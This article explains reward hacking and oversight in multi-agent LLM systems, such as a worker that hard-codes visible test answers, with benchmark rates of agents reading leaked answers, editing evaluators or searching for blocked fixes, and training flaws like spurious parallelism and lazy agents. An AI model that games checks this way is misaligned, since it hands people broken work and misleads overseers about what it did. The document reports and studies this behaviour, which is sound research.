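# Reward hacking and the oversight of sub-agents in orchestrator-worker LLM systems

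## What is an orchestrator-worker system, and how can a worker game it?

In an orchestrator-worker system, one AI agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and decides what to do with the results. These other agents are called workers, or sub-agents. Each agent consists of a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that carries out the actions the model requests. The model reads the task and outputs a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The program performs the action and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before each output. This repeats until the model outputs an answer without requesting another action. A worker's only information is its context and what its model learned in training.

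Developers build such teams because a single agent has only one context window and tends to work through a large job in sequence. Dividing the job creates a management problem, because the orchestrator usually sees a worker's report and perhaps some test results, but seldom all of the work. A worker can therefore be rated well without having done the job.

### From splitting the task to stopping

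Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's research feature works. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory in case its context overflows. It then creates workers and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each worker searches in its own context and returns condensed findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it assigns more work. If they are, it passes everything to another agent that adds citations. In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for each batch of workers to finish and could not steer them while they worked, so it had to rely mainly on the returned findings to notice that something was wrong.

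Anthropic reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. Such teams use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

Teams of coding agents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which one Claude Code session leads the team, assigns tasks and synthesises the results. According to a third-party summary on skills.sh, the lead can reject a worker's plan with feedback, and users can install a script that runs when a worker marks a task complete and can refuse the completion.

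The Chinese company Moonshot has announced larger systems. Its "Agent Swarm" for the Kimi K2.5 model was announced with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 raised those limits to 300 and 4,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports these figures but warns that they come from the company and that nobody has reproduced them independently. The paper also distinguishes teams of agents that developers have trained to coordinate from teams that developers have only deployed. Kimi is the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. The public material on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, does not disclose whether developers train them to coordinate.

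### Three workers and a test suite

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to repair a billing program. The orchestrator gives the date handling to worker A, the discount rules to worker B and the currency conversion to worker C. The program comes with a test suite that the workers can read and run, with ten tests for each part.

Worker A repairs its part and passes all ten tests. B works just as hard but misreads one discount rule and passes nine. C opens the test file, finds ten amounts with their expected answers, and writes code that returns those answers and zero for any other amount. C also passes all ten. An orchestrator that judges by the tests will rank C equal to A and above B, even though C's code will produce wrong bills for amounts that aren't in the tests.

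### What counts as reward hacking

The share of tests passed is a proxy score, a measurement that stands in for the real goal, which here is a working program. The test runner that produces the score is the evaluator. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the idea in symbols. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y on task x, and r̃(x, y) the proxy score. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

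Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves a model towards outputs that raise r̃ while lowering r\*. On a scale from 0 to 1, B's honest but flawed work scores 0.9 and is worth about as much, so r\* − r̃ is close to zero. C's code scores 1 but is worth almost nothing, so the difference is almost −1. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

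Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of reward hacking. A model can pad its answers with surface features that graders like, such as length or flattery; take shortcuts that reach the right answer without the reasoning behind it; exploit a particular judge's blind spots; or interfere with the environment itself, for instance by rewriting the tests. C left the test file alone. If it had deleted the failing tests, the damage to the billing program would have been the same, but a check on the test file would have caught the deletion.

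Three other kinds of bad work can look like reward hacking to the orchestrator. The first is honest error, which is common and includes B's case. In early versions of its research system, Anthropic found one worker exploring the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's searches on current supply chains. The workers had been given vague instructions and were not gaming a score. The second is free-riding, which means sharing in the team's reward while contributing little or nothing. It requires a pooled reward but not a flaw in the tests. C would have been free-riding if it had handed in an empty file and still collected a third of the team's credit. Moral hazard is economists' term for the wider incentive to cut corners when nobody can observe effort. The third is sabotage by an outsider, in which the bad work serves someone else's goal. If an attacker plants instructions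 on a web page and C follows them, C writes bad code for the attacker's purposes, and its score may well fall.

Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking requires intent. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) also counts ordinary optimisation that settles on a faulty proxy, even when the code contains no deliberate exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts recorded acts, such as reading a file of answers or editing a verifier. Thaman's behavioural standard is more usable for an orchestrator, which can inspect what a worker did but can only guess why. The choice of standard does affect the published rates of hacking, sometimes by a lot.

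### Scoring in training and scoring in use

A worker may face a score at two points in its life, with very different effects.

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the evaluator scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If C's lookup table and A's real repair both score ten out of ten, training reinforces both, and the model keeps the tendency to take shortcuts like C's in every later job.

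Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. The orchestrator now uses the score to decide whether to accept the output, ask for another attempt or give C work next time. Telling a worker with fixed weights that it has been "penalised" only adds text to its context. C may behave differently for the rest of the session, as it would after any other instruction, but it learns nothing that lasts beyond the session. To carry anything over to later sessions, the orchestrator has to keep its own record and consult it.

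Developers can also freeze the workers during training. In Moonshot's swarm, only the orchestrator's weights change. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which the players keep their existing abilities and only the coach improves. A lower reward can then teach the orchestrator to delegate differently, but it doesn't change C. When developers do train the workers, pooled team rewards create more opportunities for reward hacking.

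The two kinds of scoring can overlap. If a developer later trains a model on records of accepted work, the old acceptance decisions, including the mistaken ones, become training rewards.

### What the orchestrator can do about it

An orchestrator that suspects C has several sanctions available, a sanction being any cost imposed on a worker for gamed work:

- reject the output and do without it;
- send the work back with a reason, which C will read in its context;
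- down-weight C's answer where several workers have answered the same question;
- assign the part to another worker, now or in future rounds;
- remove C from the team;
- cut C's training reward, which is possible only while somebody is training C;
- report the case to a human.

Only cutting the training reward changes C's weights. The other responses protect the product or reassign the work, which may be enough for the orchestrator's task.

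Unlike human employees, A, B and C may be copies of one model with different instructions, which complicates reassigning or removing them. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes hacked and sometimes did not on tasks of identical structure, and they interpreted this as a random tendency rather than a fixed trait. If so, a fresh copy of the same model would be just as likely to hack as C was. Removing C helps when the replacement differs in its model, its instructions or its access to the tests.

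### How often single agents hack when they can

Thaman gives the most detailed breakdown by model, having tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model had a command line, Python, a folder of files and fifteen minutes per task, and its prompt did not mention evaluation or oversight. There were four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up code, and reconstructing damaged records. Each family had six steps, which were independent in some runs and chained in others, so that later steps depended on earlier output.

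Shortcuts arose from the way the tasks were laid out. In one run OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, a job of about eight tool calls. It found an index file intended for the grader and copied the answers in two. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputed the correct results, while fixed rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit:

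- taking answers from leaked metadata;
- tampering with the evaluator;
- skipping or faking required steps;
- fooling the program that reads the output;
- special-casing the visible tests, which is C's trick;
- disrupting the evaluation.

Thaman then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no misses.

The table shows the share of scored work in which each model used an exploit. The hard variants kept the same shortcuts but made the honest route longer by adding data and decoys and tightening limits.

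| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Hard variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
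| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Every model's hacking rate rose on the hard variants. For the two models that started at zero, the increase is too small to be conclusive on its own, so the claim that hacking rises on hard variants rests on the pattern across all 13 models. The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples, and R1-Zero hacked more than twenty times as often. As Thaman acknowledges, all of the later training differed between the two models, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

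The result on chains may matter most to anyone who delegates. Hacking stayed rare in chains of one or two tasks and jumped at length five. Step five is the first in each family that the agent cannot check, because the grader applies data or limits that the agent never sees. Thaman's explanation is that shortcuts become more tempting when an agent must submit work it cannot verify. A worker with one part of a larger job may often be in that position, though the benchmark did not test teams.

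The environment mattered as well. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the evaluator and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely moved, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The 6.5% is higher than the plain average of the standard rates above, about 4.6%, so the two figures probably pool different runs.)

These models are now several generations old, and newer tests have found hacking rates from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the shortcut. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder inside 89 command-line tasks and installed monitors that registered any access to them. With no warning in the prompt, the hacking rate was 22.7% of runs for Kimi K3, 30.7% for Claude Opus 5, 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 44.9% for GLM-5.2 and 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A general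 request to avoid unintended solutions roughly halved the rate for the first four but raised Gemini's to 59.8%. These rates exclude any other shortcuts the agents took, because the monitors detected only the planted ones, but they include runs in which the agent opened a file and disclosed it. In one unwarned run, for example, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

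The same paper shows that a model's hacking rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, all but Gemini, on two older benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and can only be passed by cheating, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the time. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, they hacked at most 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often with the planted folder but least often on ImpossibleBench.

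The measured rate of hacking also depends on how hacking is defined. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with optional shortcuts that raised the public score but failed on hidden data, and their judges labelled 57.1% of runs as hacking. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In the task with the highest rate, the same customers or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a customer's past values instead of predicting from general features. A competent analyst who did not know that the hidden data would contain only new customers might do the same in good faith, at least in the runs without the rule. For six of the seven agents, however, a further judge found signs in at least 88% of the clear cases that the agent recognised the shortcut.

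Closing off a shortcut does not stop agents from looking for it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave eight models 20 hard repair tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model still searched for the fix in the project's version history, in deleted records or elsewhere on the disk. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, did not. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke such attempts and tested no GPT models, so the result is better evidence that agents keep looking for a blocked shortcut than of how common the behavior is.

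In *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, an automated auditor flagged no official submissions for hacking from four of the most recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The paper attributes this partly to prompts and tasks designed to discourage hacking. Its human reviewers confirmed what the auditor had flagged, so a hack that the auditor missed could have been counted as honest work.

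Even when each worker has a low rate of hacking, the chance that at least one hacks grows with the size of the team. If each of n workers hacks independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three workers at R1-Zero's standard rate of 13.9%, it is 36%. With 100 workers at DeepSeek-V3's rate of 0.6%, it is 45%. Independence is doubtful when the workers are copies of one model, because they may all miss a flaw in the tests or all find it.

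## How does training a team create new ways to hack the reward?

The agents in those tests worked alone. When developers train a team, they often reward not only the final result but also how many workers ran at once, how useful a message looked, or whether a tool call succeeded. Each of these is another proxy score, and the orchestrator is often the one that learns to raise it. The orchestrator can then hack the reward even if every worker does exactly what it was told.

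### What a team can earn reward for

The obvious reward is whether the finished product works. But if the billing program fails, that score doesn't show whether A, B or C broke it, or whether the orchestrator split the job badly. Kimi's technical report on K2.5 notes that a correct answer doesn't prove that every worker did well, nor does a wrong one prove that they all failed. Longer runs make the problem worse, because a single score at the end has to guide hundreds of earlier decisions. Developers therefore add rewards during the run.

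Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May 2026, sorts the rewards into eight families. The right-hand column gives the main weakness of each.

| Reward family | What earns reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The team's final result | A worker can contribute nothing and still share the reward |
| Individual | Each worker's own result | Workers favour the parts that are easy to solve |
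| Role-specific | Meeting the standard for a role, such as planner or coder | The standards for different roles may not fit together |
| Process | Each step, as scored by a model or a rule | Workers add steps or write to please the scoring model |
| Tool use | Successful tool calls | Workers make redundant calls or report false successes |
| Debate or verifier | A judge's mark for a message or an output | Workers pad their messages, or share the judge's blind spots |
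| Orchestration | How well the orchestrator divides and schedules work | The orchestrator creates workers that do nothing useful |
| Hybrid | A weighted sum of several rewards | One term drowns out the others |

Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 51 have a reward family, and hybrid rewards are the largest family, with 15 works. Zhang chose the works by hand, so the counts don't show how common each type of reward is in industry. In every hybrid Zhang reviewed, developers set the weights by hand.

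Extra rewards guide a model more often, but they also give it more to exploit. If a reward adds up final success, step scores, tool calls and a judge's marks, the model can raise its total through any of the four, but only final success is tied to the right answer. Zhang noticed that methods with elaborate rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines. Reward hacking may explain this, but Zhang offers that only as a hypothesis, and the baselines differ too much for a direct comparison.

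The survey describes five recurring failures: idle workers, free-riding, padded messages, pointless tool calls, and verifiers that drift together with the models they judge. According to Zhang, published work has reported all five and measured at least two, but the survey does not identify the two. Free-riding has the clearest measurements. For the others, the evidence is mostly that developers have named the problem and designed their systems to avoid it.

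### Idle workers and the parallelism bonus

Moonshot trains the orchestrator of its swarm, with the workers frozen, by a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Left to the task score alone, an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself and never learn to delegate, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. To prevent it, Moonshot adds two bonuses to the task score:

r_orch = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

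The first term, r_perf, scores the final solution. The bonus r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, and r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that workers complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the bonuses count.

Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for actual speedup over working serially, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating workers. An idle worker saves no time, so it would count only toward the second kind of reward.

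Moonshot does not disclose the weights or the exact formula for each bonus, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that λ₁ is 0.3, r_parallel is the number of workers divided by ten, capped at 1, and r_finish is the fraction of workers that complete their subtask. The orchestrator of the billing job can use three workers or add seven more that have nothing to do, and the program scores 0.9 either way.

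| Plan | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward without the finish term | Reward with λ₂ = 0.4 | Reward with both weights at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful workers | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Three useful workers and seven with no task to complete | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| Three useful workers and seven with trivial tasks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 0.90 |

Without the finish term, the seven idle workers add 0.21 to the reward. Even if managing ten workers made the program worse and cut the task score to 0.8, the padded plan would still get a reward of 1.10, compared with 0.99 for the honest plan. Moonshot calls this behaviour spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. With the finish term added, the honest plan gets the higher reward of the first two plans if λ₂ is above 0.3.

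The finish term does not prevent the padding in the last row. The orchestrator can tell each of the seven extra workers to count the files in a folder. They all finish, and the padded plan earns more than either alternative. Whether this would work in Moonshot's system depends on how the company decides that a subtask is complete and worth doing, which it does not explain.

On its own, r_finish would also reward an orchestrator for assigning only easy work. The task score, r_perf, can be gamed too. If the orchestrator tells C to make the visible tests pass, and C takes the shortcut of writing its lookup table, r_perf rises and training reinforces the instruction. Freezing the workers doesn't prevent this, because the orchestrator can learn which instructions bring out habits the workers already have.

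In all of these cases, inspecting the workers would show only that they had followed the orchestrator's instructions. Penalising or replacing the seven extra workers would leave the cause in place, because the orchestrator created them and collected the bonus.

### Why the bonuses fade, and what critical steps count

Moonshot reduces the bonus weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the task score counts. Until then, the orchestrator can increase its reward by giving up some quality to use more workers. But the bonuses have to last long enough for the orchestrator to discover plans in which delegation helps. Zhang warns that if they disappear too early or too abruptly, the orchestrator may fall back into serial collapse. The survey found no theory of when the weights should fall or how fast.

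Removing the bonus also doesn't penalize idle workers. In the last column of the table, all three plans score 0.90, so the orchestrator no longer gains by creating idle workers, but it has no incentive to stop. A habit picked up early could persist unless the extra workers damage the result or use up a limited budget.

Moonshot does impose a budget, which it measures in what it calls critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of workers that run side by side. The measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest worker in the group:

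CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start workers A, B and C, which need 12, 20 and 9 steps, and then one more step to combine their work. The total is 43 steps, but the critical steps are 1 + 20 + 1 = 22. If the orchestrator divides B's job equally between two workers, A becomes the slowest with 12 steps, and the critical steps fall to 14. If it instead adds seven workers that each count files in one step, the critical steps stay at 22.

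Kimi's announcement of K2.5 states the intended effect, that more subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. The budget gives the orchestrator a reason to split long jobs, but it hardly discourages short, useless ones. Zhang says the measure penalises false parallelism. Under the formula, however, an idle worker counts against the budget only if it runs longer than all the others in its stage or takes up the orchestrator's own steps.

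Moonshot's published results show that the training produced useful delegation. In tests of broad web search, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the F1 score for the items found, which combines completeness and precision, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. During training, accuracy and parallelism rose together. However, Moonshot doesn't report how often spurious parallelism occurred with or without the finish term, so readers can't judge how well the term worked.

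Some suggestive evidence comes from *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside test in which ten models led teams on 400 problems of eight kinds. Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 ranked ninth in accuracy averaged over all eight kinds, although it came second at finding the causes of system failures and at a treasure-hunt game.

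A lasting habit of creating too many workers would produce this pattern, but the pattern could have other causes. Gao and colleagues used their own framework, in which the orchestrator could not call tools or answer the task itself, and they attribute K2.5's high parallelism to how readily it responds to prompts. Isolating the bonus's effect would require comparing the same model trained with and without it.

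Their measure of time saved would also make a poor training reward, because busywork can inflate it. It divides the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took. If ten workers each spent twenty minutes on busywork in parallel, the sequential time would be 200 minutes and the apparent saving would be tenfold.

### Charging for workers instead

Some newer methods reduce the orchestrator's reward for each worker it uses. In *PFedMA* (2026), the reward for each round is the improvement in answer quality, minus a penalty for unreliable responses, minus the number of agents called as a fraction of the maximum allowed. With a limit of ten, calling three workers subtracts 0.3 and calling ten subtracts 1.0. If answer quality runs from 0 to 1, the seven extra workers would have to improve it by 0.7 to offset the deduction, so calling them would clearly lower the reward if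 they were idle.

The charge also applies to useful workers. If a fourth worker improves the answer's score by 0.05 but adds a charge of 0.1, the orchestrator gets a higher reward without it. A high enough charge would push the orchestrator back towards doing too little, which is the problem Moonshot's bonus was meant to solve.

*E³-Orch* (2026) compares the cost of each decision with the average cost of the alternatives tried at the same point. An orchestrator earns extra reward if its choice lowers the cost of later work, and also if its plan is in a valid format that the system can execute. A plan that leaves out the currency conversion would be low-cost, valid and executable. Only the third part of the reward, which depends on whether the later work succeeds, could be lower because of the omission. A cost term can discourage idle workers, but training still depends on an accurate test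 of the result.

### Workers that stop contributing

Free-riding in trained teams predates LLMs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 review, describes a "lazy agent" problem in cooperative teams, in which one agent learns something useful and its partner may then stop exploring, because the partner's clumsy attempts would disturb the first agent's performance and lower their shared reward.

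*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on LLM teams. It examines ReMA, an existing method that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a "reasoning" agent carries out the steps, so the pair resembles an orchestrator with one worker. Both agents use the same weights with different instructions. They are rewarded only for the final answer, and the training method assigns that reward to every turn.

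After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or just copied and summarised what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model from attending to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. A small change meant the step had contributed little. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence dropped well below the planner's afterwards.

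The effect on accuracy is less certain, so the drop in influence is stronger evidence of laziness. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 before training and 74.4 after, a difference of about three problems. An instruction against trivial responses raised the score to 75.6 and narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoning agent still contributed less than before training.

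Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training method adjusts for the length of an attempt. The method reinforces attempts that score above the average for the same question. To keep long attempts from dominating, it divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the attempt.

Suppose two attempts are equally successful and Z is the same size in both, but one takes two turns and the other takes six. Dividing by the number of turns leaves Z/2 for the short attempt and Z/6 for the long one, so training reinforces the short attempt three times as strongly. In general, the short attempt gets the larger update unless Z in the long one is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the division favoured them.

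Zhang and colleagues' argument explains laziness only in attempts that succeed. They say that the bias also favours short attempts when both attempts score below average, because training then penalises the short one less. But their own formula implies the opposite, since a short failure gets a larger update, which pushes the model away from it more strongly.

This kind of laziness comes from how training spreads the reward over turns, not from a flaw in the test, as C's lookup table did. Because the two agents share their weights, neither gains from the other's loss, but whoever runs the team still pays for two agents and gets the work of one.

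Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for steps that influence what follows, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier output and start again, and rewarded restarts that helped. But influence is itself a proxy score. A confident mistake can change everything that follows, so the reward makes sense only alongside a check on the final answer, which they keep. Other proposed fixes reward each agent for its estimated contribution to the team's result.

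An orchestrator can make the imbalance worse. The survey by Zhang describes teams in which the orchestrator sends nearly all the work to one worker that is slightly better than the rest, leaving the others little chance to contribute. The survey found no general remedy.

### Padded debate, pointless tool calls and drifting verifiers

In some teams, agents debate and a judge scores what they write. If the judge scores each message, the agents can earn more by writing more. Suppose agents A and B disagree about a discount rule and the judge awards 0.1 for every relevant message. They earn 0.2 if they settle the disagreement in two messages and 1.0 if they take ten. Zhang reports that this has happened in debate systems but gives no rates. The proposed fix, used by a method called Debate-as-Reward, is to reward the agents for resolving the disagreement instead of for the length of the exchange.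 That removes the reason to pad the debate, although two agents could still collect the reward by quickly agreeing on a wrong answer.

Rewards for tool use have a similar weakness. To teach workers to open files and run tests instead of guessing, a developer might add 0.05 to the reward for each successful call. A worker that opens the same file twenty times would get 1.0, even though only the first call gives it new information. If the reward depends on the worker's own report, it might also claim successes that never happened.

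According to Zhang, two training systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, address this by rewarding calls only when the task succeeds. Useless calls in a successful run could still earn reward if the reward grows with the number of calls, so the condition would have to be combined with a cap or a penalty per call. The survey reports no measurements of how often workers make such calls or how much the condition reduces them.

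A drifting verifier is harder to notice because the scores can look good throughout. Suppose a copy of B's model checks B's work. It may misread the same discount rule and approve the same mistake. Training then makes the mistake more likely, and if the developer also updates the verifier from the newer model, the verifier may become even more likely to accept it. The proxy score rises while the billing program gets worse. Zhang calls this verifier collusion, but a shared blind spot is enough to cause it, without any communication or intent.

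Most of the responses Zhang lists are tests of how well a model judges work. They can reveal that a verifier and a worker have drifted together but can't prevent it. One exception, CriticLean, uses feedback from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, to train a model that criticises mathematical work. Lean's verdict doesn't depend on what another language model prefers. The same approach could work for billing rules written out formally, but it would help little in judging whether a research summary is fair. Zhang describes the wider problem as open and gives no estimate of how often it occurs.

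### Reward models that score the orchestrator

Running a whole team to score a single plan takes a lot of compute, and developers may need thousands of scores. A reward model, which learns from earlier examples to predict how good an output is, can produce scores with less compute. *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for orchestrators, called OrchRM.

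They collect intermediate results from runs of a multi-agent system and arrange them in pairs, with a better and a worse example in each, without asking people to label them. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. If two examples have scores s₁ and s₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the better example in each pair usually has the higher score. A developer can then use the score to train an orchestrator, or to pick the best of several plans an orchestrator writes, without running the workers each time. Tsang and colleagues report that the method makes training up to ten times more token-efficient and raises accuracy by up to 8% when used to choose among attempts. They describe the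 paper as work in progress.

These claims concern accuracy and cost. Tsang and colleagues do not claim that OrchRM resists gaming, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested it for that. OrchRM scores the orchestration without running the workers, so an orchestrator trained on it could learn to write plans that look like the winning examples. If those examples tended to include detailed instructions and several specialists, the orchestrator might add both to jobs that needed neither, and the score itself would not reveal the mistake.

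*MAS-Gate* (2026) relies less on its learned score. It estimates the impact of each agent's part in a run, averages the estimates, and combines the average with a check of whether the final answer was correct. Averaging has an advantage over adding because a worker with no impact lowers an average but leaves a sum unchanged. That helps only if the scoring model recognises an idle worker. The paper reports that adding the learned score to a reward based on correctness alone improved performance, including on unfamiliar tasks. But this gain doesn't show what happens when an orchestrator trains against the score long enough to find its errors.

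One could test OrchRM directly by training an orchestrator on its score and regularly running a sample of the plans with real workers. If the score kept rising while the share of successful runs fell, the orchestrator would be hacking the reward model. A check requiring less compute would be to take plans known to work, add a few workers with nothing useful to do, and see whether the score goes up.

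## How can credit and blame be divided among workers?

The simplest way to divide a team's reward is to give every worker the same amount. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that equal rewards hide individual contributions and can encourage free-riding.

Suppose n workers split the team's reward equally. If one worker's effort raises the total by d, its own share rises by only d/n. In a team of three, worker C might raise the total by 0.3 but receive only 0.1. If the effort also incurred a penalty of 0.15 for C, for instance for token use, C would do better by idling, even though the team would lose 0.3 and C would avoid a penalty of only 0.15.

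Training can reward idleness even when effort carries no penalty. If A and B do enough for the tests to pass while C hands in an empty file, training reinforces the empty file as strongly as the repairs. Zhang's survey calls this effect of uniform rewards credit diffusion. The error tends to average out over many attempts, because the team fails more often when C neglects something that matters. But several of the experiments below used only four to eight attempts per task, and in a large team one worker's conduct has little effect on the shared reward.

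### Two measures of a worker's contribution

A difference reward pays a worker the team's score minus the score the team would have had without it:

Dᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

Here N is the whole team, i is the worker, and v(S) is the score achieved by a group of workers S. Wolpert and Tumer described this idea in 2001.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the workers joining the team one at a time, and record how much the score rises when worker i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of joining:

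φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the workers in S join before i. If an empty team scores zero, the Shapley values add up to the full team's score, whereas difference rewards often don't. But Shapley values take far more work to calculate. For a team of ten, a developer would have to score 1,024 possible groups, compared with 11 for difference rewards.

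In the billing job, each worker has its own ten tests, so no worker's result depends on another's. Under both rules, each worker gets credit for the tests it passed, which is ten for A, nine for B and ten for C. An idle worker would get no credit, but C gets more credit for its lookup table than B gets for its honest attempt.

The rules give different answers when contributions overlap or depend on each other. Contributions overlap if, for example, the orchestrator asks all three workers to write the currency conversion and the team scores 1 if at least one version passes the tests. They depend on each other in a different job, shown in the last row of the table, where the program passes only if all three workers' parts pass.

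| What makes the tests pass | Equal shares (A, B, C) | Difference rewards (A, B, C) | Shapley values (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C's lookup table | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Either A's honest code or C's lookup table | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 0, 0 | ½, 0, ½ |
| All three parts together | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

When only C's lookup table passes, removing C lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the difference reward and the Shapley value both give C all the credit. When A has also solved the task honestly, removing either A or C leaves the score at 1, because the other's version still passes. Both difference rewards are then zero, and A gets no credit for working code. The Shapley value credits whichever of the two joins first, averaged over the six possible orders. Each joins before the other in three of them, so each gets one half. If A and C share weights, training then reinforces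 the honest code and the lookup table equally in the same model.

The flaw is in the score, not in either rule, since C's code did make the tests pass. If the tests used amounts that C had never seen, its code would fail, and both rules would give A all the credit when A had solved the task.

This holds in general because both rules are linear in the score. The proxy score is the true value minus the proxy gap, r̃ = r\* − Δ, so a worker's credit splits in the same way:

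credit for r̃ = credit for r\* − credit for Δ

When C's lookup table is the only version that passes, C's credit for true value is 0 and its credit for the gap is −1, so it receives 0 − (−1) = 1. Dividing a gameable score exactly therefore credits the hacker with the full amount the hack added. These rules can't prevent hacking, but they can prevent free-riding, because an empty file adds nothing to either score.

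### What training methods for LLM teams calculate

Leaving a worker out is harder in an LLM team than in the formula, because later agents read what earlier ones wrote. Li and colleagues study a team of two agents, one that thinks and one that solves, and compare the team's actual result with its result when one agent is missing. Assigning credit this way often improved results on mathematics problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

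Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent gives the later agents an empty message, which they would rarely see in a normal run. Any trouble this causes them counts towards the missing agent's credit. The paper proves that extra runs don't shrink this error. The error doesn't change the ranking of one agent's possible messages, but it can distort the comparisons between agents that an orchestrator needs when deciding which agents to reward.

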